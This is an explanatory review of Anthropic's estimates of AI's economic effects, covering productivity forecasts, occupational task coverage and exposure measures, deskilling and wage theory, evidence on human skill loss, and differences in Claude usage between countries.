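The most telling change is the lower estimate of time savings. Peter McCrory, who co-wrote both the November 2025 study and the September 2026 paper, had used an average gain of about 1.6 on the logarithmic scale, based on Claude's estimates. For mid-2026, the new paper uses 0.30 to 0.45, about a quarter as much, based on field trials and on firms at the forefront of AI use. Anthropic's economists chose not to rely on Claude's estimates of time saved when they had measurements from workplaces.

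With these smaller gains and everything else unchanged, the November calculation would give between 0.3 and 0.5 points instead of 1.8. It would need no further cut for failures, because a trial that times the whole job already includes the time lost to bad answers.

Korinek and colleagues also set σ at 0.5, though they note that published estimates fall on both sides of 1. In their model, workers can move between tasks, so a σ of 0.5 holds back growth less than it does in the January formula. Still, their choice suggests that the January results with bottlenecks deserve more weight than the 1.0 and 1.2 in Anthropic's summary.

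Despite smaller savings and real bottlenecks, the new model produces more growth than the old one in its substantial scenario, though less in its modest one. Four years at the old model's 1.0 to 1.2 extra points a year would raise output by 4 to 5 percent, compared with 1.6 percent in the modest scenario and 8.3 percent in the substantial one.

Most of the extra growth in the substantial scenario comes from capital. TFP is 3.1 percent higher than without AI, but the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger, because computers have taken over work that people used to do and the economy needs many more computers. The result depends on how readily investors supply that capital. If the supply responds a third as strongly as Korinek and colleagues assume, GDP rises by 6.4 percent instead of 8.3, and the average wage ends up 1.6 percent lower than it would have been without AI.

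Faster discovery of new ideas adds little in any scenario. Research speeds up, but it still needs physical experiments, and the benefits take decades to build up. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues regard this estimate as a likely lower bound because, apart from its input assumptions, the model doesn't account for better research improving AI during the period.

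Outside economists who read a draft disagreed with parts of the model. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page that lets users try their own assumptions, more than one thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress. Some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already showed. Fortune (2026) names Ben Moll, who read the draft, among the economists who doubt that growth will reach the most dramatic levels.

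The public's expectations fall near the middle. Anthropic surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and ran their answers through the model. In the median result, GDP in 2030 was 8.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time on tasks suited to it, while 49 percent expected it to cut the time by at least half.

### Other economists' forecasts

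Published forecasts of AI's effect on productivity range from almost nothing to more than Anthropic's original figure. Korinek and colleagues say the 1.6 percent GDP gain in their modest scenario is slightly higher than MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's 2025 estimate and similar to figures that economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published in 2024 and 2025. They compare their substantial scenario to Goldman Sachs's 2023 forecast of about 1.5 extra percentage points of labour productivity growth a year and to the Penn Wharton Budget Model's 2025 estimate.

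Anthropic's first estimate was near the top of this range. The adjusted figures of 1.0 and 1.2 are below the Goldman Sachs forecast but still far above Acemoglu's.

Acemoglu used the same theorem as Anthropic, so the method can't explain a gap that large. Its source is clearer when Anthropic's November estimate is compared with the modest scenario, which ends up close to Acemoglu's result. In the modest scenario, people use AI for 4 percent of all work by 2030 (20 percent of the 20 percent that it affects), with a gain of 0.30 on the logarithmic scale. The November estimate is equivalent to about 11 percent of all work with a gain of 1.6. That is nearly three times as much work and more than five times the gain, so the total is about fifteen times as large. The amount of work differs partly because the November estimate assumes full adoption after ten years. But the larger part of the gap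 comes from the saving per task, and the trials are closer to the lower figure for that saving.

A more recent forecast matches the January report better. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, expects US labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent, according to 冯 (2026), *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, published in July by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. That increase of about 1 percentage point matches Anthropic's adjusted API figure, but Furman reasons differently. He says perhaps a tenth of firms have worked out how to get large gains from AI, most barely use it, and some are less productive for now because they have hired people to experiment with it. In his view, growth would come from the other firms catching up, even if the models stopped improving.

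### US productivity so far

US labour productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and by 1.6 percent a year after that, according to ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank. If AI were already adding 1 to 2 percentage points a year, growth should now be around 3 percent or more.

Economists disagree about whether AI has begun to raise productivity growth. In February 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported the optimistic view that productivity growth had doubled in 2025. On this view, firms spend the first years of a new technology investing and learning, which holds productivity down, and then start to benefit. But *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from *The Economist* published in The Nightly, reports an estimate, made before the official figures came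 out, that productivity grew by about 1.9 percent in 2025, just below the long-run average.

Labour productivity can rise without better technology, because firms get more out of the workers and machines they already have when demand is strong. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that measured growth of roughly 2.5 percent no longer looks like a technology boom after adjusting for hours worked or for how intensively firms use their resources.

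Fortune (2026) reported in May that labour productivity had risen solidly in recent years, while TFP had barely grown since a surge after the pandemic. Researchers at the Federal Reserve took this to mean that individual employees were working faster but the workforce as a whole had not necessarily become more efficient. The gap may also reflect firms' investment in more equipment per worker, which raises labour productivity without raising TFP. In the 1990s, labour productivity similarly began to grow faster before the full benefits of the internet arrived.

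The 2026 figures give the optimists less support. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that labour productivity growth had slowed in 2026 and that TFP growth, recalculated with the new data, was negative. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June, conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

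None of this directly contradicts the Anthropic estimates, because so little of the adoption they assume has happened yet. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affects 14 percent of work tasks and that people use it for about 10 percent of that work. If the gain is 0.30 to 0.45 where people use AI, the November method gives a total increase in output per hour of about 0.4 to 0.6 percent. In July, Furman estimated a similar total of about half a point since 2019. An effect that small, spread over several years, is almost impossible to detect in data where growth can easily change by a point from one year to the next.

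In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Furman still called the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large". Furman attributes most of AI's effect on the economy so far to spending. Building data centres has raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, and the accompanying stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6 percent. The gain from construction is small because the US imports most of the equipment. These effects come from people and companies buying more, so they are separate from the time savings that Anthropic tries to measure, and they could disappear if the boom ends.

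Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists expect the next year or two to show which of their scenarios is unfolding. In their own model, the three scenarios barely differ before the end of 2027, so this could be too early.

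## How much of each occupation Claude covers

The productivity estimate counts only tasks that appear in Claude's traffic, so it depends on how much of each occupation those tasks make up. By November 2025, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49 percent of occupations, up from 36 percent in the first edition of the Index.

The underlying measure, task coverage, is the number of an occupation's O*NET tasks that appear in Claude usage data, divided by the number O*NET lists. In the first edition, Handa and colleagues found that few occupations had high coverage:

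| Tasks with Claude use | Share of occupations | Example at that level |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 57% | |
| At least 25% | 36% | Physical therapists: research and patient education, but no hands-on treatment |
| At least 50% | 11% | Marketing managers: market research and strategy, but no trade shows |
| At least 75% | 4% | Foreign language teachers: planning courses, but no student records |

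A task counts if it appears in at least 15 conversations, so an occupation with 20 listed tasks can reach the 25 percent mark with 75 conversations out of a million. Some of those conversations may come from people outside the occupation.

The 49 percent is also a share of occupations, so an occupation with very few workers counts as much as one with millions. The figure doesn't measure how many people in either use Claude.

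### Why the figure can only rise

Anthropic calculated the 49 percent figure by pooling data from its reports. A task that passed the threshold in any sample still counts even if nobody uses Claude for it again, so the figure can rise but not fall.

Pooling can also raise the figure when people's behaviour hasn't changed. Suppose a task averages 12 of every million conversations, slightly below the 15 needed to count. By chance, it would still reach 15 in about 23 percent of samples of a million, and the chance that it would do so in at least one of four samples is about 64 percent. This probably explains some of the rise from 36 to 49 percent. It would be fairer to compare the first sample with November's alone.

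The next sample, from February 2026, barely changed the pooled figure and contained far fewer new tasks than November's. Perhaps most of the tasks that suit a chat had already appeared. But a sample of fixed size can't show growth in total use. If Claude's total traffic and its use for a rare task both double, that task still appears about as often in a million conversations.

### How news outlets reported it

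Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* reports that 49 percent of jobs "can now use AI" for at least a quarter of their tasks. Min's *Will AI replace jobs?*, written for Euronews, uses almost the same words. The figure records what people have tried with Claude, though "can" suggests it measures what AI is able to do. A job may suit AI well even if few of its workers use Claude, and a task counts towards the 49 percent even if Claude failed at it every time.

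Some outlets also got the numbers wrong. Goldman's Fortune article *Worried about AI taking your job?* (2026) gave the new figure as 44 percent and attributed the 36 percent to "the last report", although it came from the first edition, three editions before the January 2026 report. Axios originally dated the 36 percent to three months before and later corrected the date. Min called the change a "13 per cent increase", but it was 13 percentage points, or about 36 percent more occupations.

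### Effective AI coverage

Task coverage treats every task as equal, whether it takes five minutes a month or most of the day. In the January report, Anthropic added a second measure, effective AI coverage, which it defines as the percentage of a worker's day that Claude can perform successfully:

effective AI coverage = sum over all tasks of (share of working time × success rate)

The success rates come from Claude.ai conversations. The time shares combine Claude's estimates of how long each task takes with O*NET survey data on how often workers do it. Tasks that don't appear in the data add nothing to an occupation's coverage.

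Take an invented job with three tasks that fill 60, 30 and 10 percent of the working time, and suppose Claude succeeds 70 percent of the time at any task it covers. The two measures can then rank the same job very differently:

| Tasks that Claude covers | Task coverage | Effective AI coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Only the longest | 33% | 42% |
| Only the two shorter ones | 67% | 28% |
| All three | 100% | 70% |

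Anthropic found that occupations with high task coverage generally have lower effective coverage than task coverage. It says this may be because Claude fails at important tasks or misses the ones that take the most time. But the formula also makes this result hard to avoid. At the average Claude.ai success rate of 67 percent, effective coverage is higher only if the covered tasks' share of the workday is more than about one and a half times their share of the occupation's tasks. For an occupation with 90 percent task coverage, the covered tasks would have to fill more than 134 percent of the workday, which is impossible.

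The measure also assumes that a 70 percent success rate lets Claude take over 70 percent of the time a task requires. But people may bring only the easier parts of a task to a chat, and they have to check the results. The phrase "percentage of a worker's day" therefore likely overstates how much Claude could take over, and the measure is more useful for comparing occupations than for estimating hours.

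### Which occupations move up or down

Data entry keyers have one of the highest effective coverage scores, although Claude covers only two of their nine tasks. One of the two, reading source documents and entering the data, takes up most of their day, and Claude usually succeeds at it. The measure is probably most convincing for this occupation, because copying data from a document is much the same in a chat as in an office. Anthropic thinks AI probably replaces manual work here.

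Medical transcriptionists, who turn doctors' recordings into written records, also move up because the tasks Claude covers are the ones they do most often and spend the most time on.

Microbiologists move down when coverage is weighted by time spent and Claude's success rate. Claude covers half of their tasks, but they spend more time on hands-on research with specialised laboratory equipment than on those tasks. If the covered half took up 30 percent of their time and Claude succeeded at 67 percent of it, their effective coverage would be about 20 percent.

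Teachers and software developers also move down. Anthropic describes them as "relatively less affected", but the comparison is between each occupation's effective coverage and its own task coverage. Software developers' effective coverage could be well below their task coverage and still be higher than that of most other occupations.

For developers, the likely reason is that Claude covers many of their tasks but succeeds less often than average. Claude succeeds at 61 percent of software requests. At that rate, a job's effective coverage couldn't exceed 61 percent even if Claude covered every task.

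Claude can help teachers with marking and lesson plans, but it can't run a classroom. Even teachers' reduced score may be too high. Anthropic notes that some conversations match the task of giving a lecture, but that it's unclear how these would shorten a teacher's lectures. For example, a student at home who asks Claude to explain photosynthesis might produce such a match.

### What a chat shows about radiology

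Radiologists move up because Claude has high success rates on their two main tasks, interpreting diagnostic images and writing reports on them. Most of their other listed tasks are hands-on or administrative, so their task coverage is low.

The conversations behind those success rates may have little to do with hospital work. A patient might ask what a sentence in a scan report means, a medical student might ask about a practice image, or a radiologist might want help with wording. All of these could match a radiologist's tasks, and Claude could reasonably judge them all successful. But the transcript generally can't show whether the patient turned out to have a tumour. A radiologist also reads the scan alongside the patient's history and is responsible for anything they miss. The high score is therefore weak evidence that Claude could do this work in a hospital.

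Hospitals do use AI to read scans, but mostly through specialised tools. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans to the front of the queue. Some also draft a first interpretation. Wu argues that radiologists can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the system is wrong.

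These tools don't always save time either. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says detection tools can slow down radiologists, who have to follow up everything the software flags to work out which findings are real.

Radiology is also well known for a forecast that went wrong. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five or ten years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that demand for radiologists is growing fast and that their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. According to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology employment to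 grow 5 percent from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations. Data from the job site Indeed also show more radiology jobs in 2025 than five years earlier.

This is good evidence that AI hasn't replaced radiologists so far, but AI could still be saving them time. Experts told CNN that an ageing population and greater use of scans are probably increasing demand, which could outweigh any time saved on each scan. The official projection is weaker evidence than the jobs data, because such forecasts have historically been little more informative than extending past trends.

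### Observed exposure

Effective coverage doesn't distinguish between a company that automates a task and a student who practises it. Massenkoff and McCrory introduced a measure that makes this distinction, called observed exposure, in *Labor market impacts of AI*, a March 2026 paper for Anthropic. They used it to study the risk that AI displaces workers, but found no clear rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations.

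A task counts towards observed exposure if a language model could in theory speed it up substantially and it appears often enough in work-related Claude use. Fully automated use gets full weight, and augmentative use gets half. Massenkoff and McCrory then average across tasks, weighting each by its share of working time. Unlike effective coverage, observed exposure includes API data and does not account for success rates.

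Suppose people use Claude at work for only one of the three tasks in the invented job, the one that takes 60 percent of the time. Observed exposure would be 60 percent if they always automated the task and 30 percent if they always worked through it with Claude. If only students used Claude for the task instead, observed exposure would be zero.

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent. Customer service representatives come second because their main tasks increasingly appear in API traffic, and data entry keyers are at 67 percent. About 30 percent of US workers, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics, are in occupations with no observed exposure.

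The theoretical part comes from ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. They rated a task 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. For computing occupations, Anthropic puts theoretical exposure by this standard at 94 percent and observed exposure at 33 percent.

Some of the gap is AI use that hasn't happened yet. For example, authorising prescription refills scored 1 in the 2023 ratings, but Massenkoff and McCrory never saw Claude do it. Legal limits, missing software or the need for human checks can delay such uses. In Anthropic's 2026 survey of Claude users, workers' estimates of how much of their job AI could do fell between the theoretical and observed figures.

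But the gap also exists because the two figures measure different things. A task that AI makes twice as fast still needs a person for half the original time, so 94 percent doesn't mean that AI could do 94 percent of the work. Observed exposure also leaves out people who use other companies' AI. And if workers used Claude for every task in a job but always collaborated with it, the job would score only 50 percent. Massenkoff and McCrory expect observed use to grow until it covers the theoretical area, but under their weights, people would have to hand over far more of the work to Claude as well as use it more widely.

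The theoretical ratings are also out of date, since they are based on a model that could read at most 2,000 words at a time and had no access to recent facts. Observed exposure counts only tasks rated feasible in 2023, so it can miss work that AI has become able to do since then. This seems to be a small problem so far, because tasks rated 0 account for only 3 percent of Claude usage.

Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that they had to make judgement calls at every step, such as how much use is enough to count and how much less weight to give augmentation than automation. They report that occupations keep nearly the same ranking under many alternative choices, which supports the order of the list. But a score such as 75 percent could still change considerably if augmentation were weighted differently.

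### Exposure or popularity?

In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) argue that scores based on chat logs mix up how useful AI is for an occupation with how many of its workers use a particular product. Food preparation, for example, accounts for 8.8 percent of US jobs but only 0.7 percent of Claude conversations in their data. An occupation can therefore look less exposed because few of its workers use Claude.

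To correct for this, Yin and Ogut divide each occupation's score by the ratio of its share of conversations to its share of jobs. In one check, Massenkoff and McCrory had found that the government expects slightly slower job growth in more exposed occupations. When Yin and Ogut repeat that check, the correction shrinks the link by 45 percent.

The correction probably removes some real exposure too. Programmers may be so common among Claude's users because AI helps them more than it helps most people, and dividing by their numbers treats their greater use of Claude as an error. Yin and Ogut partly allow for this by treating the original and corrected results as two ends of a range. They also say Massenkoff and McCrory's measure weights tasks by their share of conversations, but Massenkoff and McCrory describe a threshold that a task either passes or doesn't. Extra conversations matter less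 once a task has passed, so the original measure may be distorted by less than 45 percent.

The choice of measure could still have large practical effects. Yin and Ogut calculate that if a $10 billion retraining fund relied on a ranking based on platform use, 39 percent of the money would go to occupations that the corrected ranking doesn't identify as exposed.

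## Whether Claude takes the more skilled or the more routine parts of a job

Pay and hiring may depend more on which part of a job Claude can do than on how much of it. Anthropic estimates that the tasks people bring to Claude require about a year more schooling than the average task in the US economy. Without those tasks, most jobs would require less skill than they do now. Anthropic calls this "deskilling" but says this is not necessarily a prediction.

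Anthropic's calculation covers deskilling in the sense that a job comes to require less skill, as when a travel agent stops planning trips and only prints tickets. It does not cover the other sense, in which a person loses a skill, or never learns it, because AI does the work.

### A schooling level for each task

O*NET doesn't list how much schooling each task requires, so Anthropic estimated it. First, the language model all-mpnet-base-v2 turned each task description into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Then Anthropic trained a ridge regression, a kind of linear regression that limits the weight given to any one input, to predict an occupation's education level from the descriptions of its tasks. Anthropic used the prediction for each task as its estimate of the schooling that task requires.

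For example, legal secretary is a 12-year occupation, so all of its tasks count as 12-year tasks in the training data. One of those tasks is searching legal publications and databases for laws and court decisions relevant to a case. Its description resembles the tasks of lawyers and paralegals, and the regression predicts 17.7 years for it.

The schooling level therefore measures how much a description resembles the work of people with more education. That is probably a fair guide in most cases, but legal secretaries evidently do such searches without 17.7 years of schooling. Anthropic also does not report checking these estimates against known requirements for individual tasks. The estimates are separate from the 12.2 years in the earlier sections, which is the schooling needed to understand the average prompt.

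Tasks that appear in the Claude.ai data require an average of 14.4 years of education, roughly a two-year college degree in the US, compared with 13.2 years for all tasks in the economy, weighted by employment.

This gap doesn't show that Claude takes the skilled part of any particular job. In an economy with equal numbers of analysts, whose tasks all require 16 years of schooling, and cooks, whose tasks all require 11, the overall average would be 13.5 years. If Claude covered half of the analysts' tasks and none of the cooks', the covered tasks would average 16 years, but removing them would change neither job's average.

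### Removing the covered tasks

To see what happens within jobs, Anthropic deleted the covered tasks from each occupation and compared the average schooling level before and after. These are some of its examples, with the schooling levels it gives:

| Occupation | Tasks that Claude covers | Tasks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Travel agents | Planning and selling tour packages (13.5), computing travel costs (13.4) | Printing or requesting tickets (12.0), collecting payment (11.5) |
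| Technical writers | Analysing developments in a field to see what needs revising (18.7), reviewing published material and recommending changes (16.4) | Drawing sketches (13.6), observing production and experiments (13.5) |
| Property managers | Maintaining sales records (12.8), comparing rents with market rates (12.6) | Securing loans, negotiating with architecture firms, meeting with boards |

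The four travel agent tasks average 12.6 years. Without the two that Claude covers, the average falls to 11.75. For the technical writer tasks, it falls from 15.55 to 13.55. Anthropic chose these sample tasks to illustrate the effect, so the change for the whole job could be much smaller.

Claude covers property managers' routine administration and leaves the work that needs professional judgement or a meeting in person. Anthropic describes such cases as rarer than those in which Claude takes the more skilled work.

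Some of the estimates look doubtful. 18.7 years of education is more than a typical master's degree requires, which seems too much for deciding whether a manual needs updating. The task's wording, "analyze developments in specific field", probably resembles descriptions of research jobs, which could have raised the estimate. If the estimate is too high, the estimated loss of skill for technical writers is also too high.

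Several teaching occupations also become less skilled when the tasks Claude covers are removed, because Claude covers grading, advising students, writing grants and conducting research but not classroom work. Classroom work requires less schooling by the report's measure, though holding children's attention may well be harder than grading their homework.

The report gives no figure for the average fall across all jobs, but the two averages allow a rough estimate. If Claude covered a quarter of all tasks (a share assumed for illustration), the remaining tasks would average 12.8 years, 0.4 below the current level.

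The simpler questions that new users asked in February 2026 probably wouldn't change the result much, because those questions added few new tasks and the exercise doesn't account for how often a task appears.

### What losing expert tasks does to pay

Anthropic based the exercise on work by two MIT economists, David Autor and Neil Thompson. In *Expertise* (2025), they assume that a worker who can do a difficult task can also do every easier one, and that everyone in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines don't. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can take the job.

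Their main example compares two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their pay rose 39 percent after inflation, from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour, while their number fell 32 percent. Inventory clerks lost the tasks that needed training, such as computing prices, and kept counting and stocking. Their pay fell 13 percent and their number rose 175 percent.

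Lecture slides that Autor used at MIT (2026) summarise the theory for an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks:

| Tasks lost | Productivity | Expertise needed | Employment | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Up | Down | Up | Flat or down |
| Inexpert | Up | Up | Flat or down | Up |

Autor and Thompson tested the theory on 303 US occupations. They measured a task's expertise by how rare and specialised the words in its description are, then compared the tasks listed for each occupation in 1977 and 2018. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), an essay that applies the theory to AI, they report that when an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between occupations, wages rose by 18 percent and employment fell.

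Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for the employment pattern. There may be fewer accounting clerks because each one gets more done and employers need only so much bookkeeping, rather than because there is a shortage of qualified people.

Applying this theory, Anthropic suggests that travel agents and technical writers might earn less while more people do these jobs, and that property managers might earn more while their number shrinks. So deskilling in this sense doesn't mean that jobs disappear, and upskilling is bad for property managers who can't handle the harder negotiations.

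Anthropic's use of averages can be misleading. Suppose a job has three tasks that require 18, 16 and 12 years of schooling, and Claude takes the 16-year one. The average falls from 15.3 to 15, but the job still requires 18 years of schooling, so nobody new qualifies for it. In a theoretical model, Gans (2026, *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*) likewise finds that wages follow a job's most expert task if the market price of expertise stays the same. The removal exercise would predict pay better if it also reported the hardest task left in each job.

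### Schooling is a poor substitute for expertise

Anthropic itself gives the counterexample of an electrician connecting wires to circuit breakers and transformers. Autor and Thompson's method would rate this task as highly expert, while Anthropic's rates it as needing little schooling. The schooling a job requires could therefore fall in the exercise even if few people can do the work that remains.

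The difference matters for pay. Autor and Thompson find that occupations with one standard deviation more expertise pay 16 to 31 percent more, after accounting for workers' education and the type of occupation. The two measures are most likely to differ for practical trades and probably match more often for office jobs such as technical writing.

The consultancy PwC (2026) independently used a measure of expertise to estimate that AI lowers the expertise required in about half of advertised jobs worldwide, including those for medical secretaries and IT systems administrators, and raises it in about a quarter. This supports the direction of Anthropic's result, but PwC's figures also come from estimates of which tasks AI can automate, so they don't show that the jobs have changed.

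### Covered tasks that people still do

The exercise removes every covered task from a job, even if people worked through the task with Claude instead of handing it over. A technical writer who asks Claude for comments on a draft, for example, is still reviewing the draft. This kind of use, which the report calls augmentation, made up 52 percent of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025.

People seem to stay closely involved in better-paid work. In June 2026, Anthropic compared work conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations with those matched to the lowest-paid third. Claude produced 1.34 times as much output per turn in the best-paid group, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic sees this as a sign that Claude adds to people's work more than it displaces them. This reading is reasonable, though the extra turns may also mean that Claude needed more correcting.

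Anthropic also says that Claude does worst on the most complex tasks, which could make experts more valuable because they can understand and check its work. The data support this only weakly. Success on Claude.ai barely falls as prompts require more schooling, so work at every level needs checking.

Research on freelancers offers some evidence against the idea. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) describes research in which freelancers in occupations more exposed to generative AI lost contracts and earnings. Experienced, top-rated freelancers did no better than others, and may have done worse. If the ability to judge AI's work were already scarce and valuable, these experienced freelancers should have had an advantage. But many clients buy text or images, which they can judge for themselves, unlike a legal opinion or a diagnosis.

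### When the remaining work gains value

The removal exercise also leaves out what workers do with the time they save. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model a job in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others, so one badly done task lowers the value of the whole job. When a machine takes over a task, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining ones and does them better.

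Suppose a property manager splits an eight-hour day equally between keeping records and negotiating. If the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the day's work is the product of the two qualities, the day is worth 4 × 4 = 16. If software then keeps the records as well as the manager did, the manager can negotiate all day, and the value rises to 4 × 8 = 32. With software half as good, the value would be 2 × 8 = 16, the same as without software.

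Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise when AI automates part of a job, and that adding up exposed tasks overstates displacement when tasks depend on each other. The bottleneck tasks that held back growth in Anthropic's productivity estimate can therefore raise the pay of the people who do them, at least until AI can do the whole job.

Extra time helps property managers more than travel agents, because an extra hour can improve a negotiation but does little for printing tickets or collecting payments. The argument that extra time helps workers is therefore weakest for the jobs that lose the most skill in Anthropic's exercise, unless employers give those workers better tasks.

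Employers might redesign jobs when AI takes over some tasks. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, a July 2026 article, Gans gives the example of a hospital where AI starts to read scans. The hospital could give radiologists a broader job that combines advising other doctors with overseeing the AI, or it could divide that work between two specialists. A study that keeps the old list of tasks would miss either change. In his theoretical paper, Gans shows that such a study can even get the direction of AI's effect on wages wrong. He also stresses the role of demand. If AI makes legal work cheaper, people may buy more of it, or law firms may need fewer lawyers.

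*What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) finds that new kinds of work have historically created new expertise that employers pay extra for. But the gains often go to people other than those who lost out. Autor and Thompson note that factory workers displaced by automation rarely became programmers. A travel agent whose planning work disappears may benefit little from a new occupation that requires different training.

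### What has happened to wages and hiring

The evidence from earlier technologies is less hopeful. Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, measured exposure by comparing the wording of patents with descriptions of job tasks. Employment and wages both fell in occupations highly exposed to software and industrial robots. In Autor and Thompson's theory, by contrast, employment and wages move in opposite directions.

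The studies disagree partly because Webb looks at how much of a job a technology can do, while Autor and Thompson look at which part it can do. Autor and Thompson also looked separately at the number of tasks and found that occupations that lost tasks shrank, as in Webb's results. But they found no fall in wages in those occupations, so the two studies still conflict on pay.

Webb also found that AI, unlike software and robots, is directed at high-skilled tasks. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that the tasks Claude is used for require more education than average (14.4 years against 13.2), although the patents Webb studied date from before ChatGPT.

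More recently, Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey tested the theory on generative AI by analysing hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), postings fell by 6.1 percent on average in occupations with many exposed tasks. Wages rose where AI could do the routine parts of a job and fell where it could do the specialised parts, as they did for junior software engineers.

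The wage results fit Autor and Thompson, and the overall fall in postings is closer to Webb. However, *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes wages as only slightly higher over the next two and a half years. Job postings show only what employers offer new recruits, so the pay of people already in these jobs may have changed differently.

AI may also affect workers in the same occupation differently. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, project wages with a model in which each person is better at some tasks than others. In their projections, moderate exposure to AI raises wages on average and high exposure lowers them, with large differences within occupations. Social skills become more valuable and analytical skills less valuable. A travel agent who is good with customers could therefore gain from the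 same change that hurts a colleague who is better at planning routes.

### Whether people lose skills

If experts become more valuable because they can check AI's work, people need to keep the skills to check it. The best-known evidence of skill loss among experienced workers comes from colonoscopy. After clinics introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 22.4 percent of colonoscopies, down from 28.4 percent before.

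*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections to reading this as a loss of skill. The study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. The number of adenomas found per procedure and the detection of advanced growths didn't fall significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had become worse. *Brainrot* (2026), an overview of research on deskilling, mentions that colonoscopies were randomly assigned to use AI or not. That doesn't solve the problem of differing patients, because the drop was between the periods before and after AI arrived, and patients weren't randomly assigned to those periods.

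The evidence is somewhat stronger for people who are still learning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After they started using AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review in which several studies found that people did better with generative AI, but once they lost access to it, they had no advantage and sometimes did worse.

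In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked an AI for help did worse after the researchers took it away. Their later results depended more on how much they had kept reasoning for themselves than on how often they had asked. People who found the puzzles hard were probably more likely to ask, so the help may not have caused all the difference.

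Interviews suggest that a similar problem can arise at work. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study of recruiters who use generative AI, some junior recruiters feared that they couldn't do parts of their job without it. The people who delegated most to Claude in Anthropic's 2026 survey, however, felt that their skills were growing in value. Both could be right, since someone can get better at directing AI while getting worse at the work itself. But neither study tested what people could do without AI, and people are often poor judges of that. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* also describes experiments in which ChatGPT raised people's scores on logic problems and they overestimated how well they had done.

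## How use differs between countries, and the warning about inequality

Anthropic compares countries using the Anthropic AI Usage Index (AUI), a country's share of Claude.ai use divided by its share of the working-age population. Denmark scored 2.1 in November 2025, so its share of use was about twice its share of the working-age population.

The ranking is different for total use, which Anthropic found was highest in the US, India, Japan, the UK and South Korea. A populous country can rank high in total use but low on the AUI. For example, a country with 18 percent of the working-age population and 6 percent of the use (invented figures) would be near the top in total use but have an AUI of only 0.33.

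The AUI is also relative, so if people everywhere used Claude twice as much, no country's score would change. A country's score can fall even when its people use Claude more, if use grows faster elsewhere.

### Income and use

Countries with 1 percent higher GDP per person tend to have about 0.7 percent more Claude use per person. At that rate, a country twice as rich as another has about 1.6 times the use (2 to the power of 0.7), and one ten times as rich has about 5 times the use. Anthropic found the same relationship in its September 2025 edition, and noted that high-use countries generally have reliable internet and economies built on knowledge work. Anthropic doesn't claim that income itself drives use, because income rises together with education and many other factors.

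The comparison leaves out many countries, including China, where Anthropic doesn't operate. Anthropic locates conversations by IP address and drops traffic from VPNs, which hide where a user is, and from hosting services. It also excludes the Seychelles, where much of the traffic that week was abusive, and any country with fewer than 200 conversations in the sample. In the February 2026 data, Fan and Nguyen count 59 countries below that threshold, with 4,236 conversations between them. A small, poor country reaches the threshold only if its people use Claude unusually often, so the true relationship with income may be steeper than 0.7.

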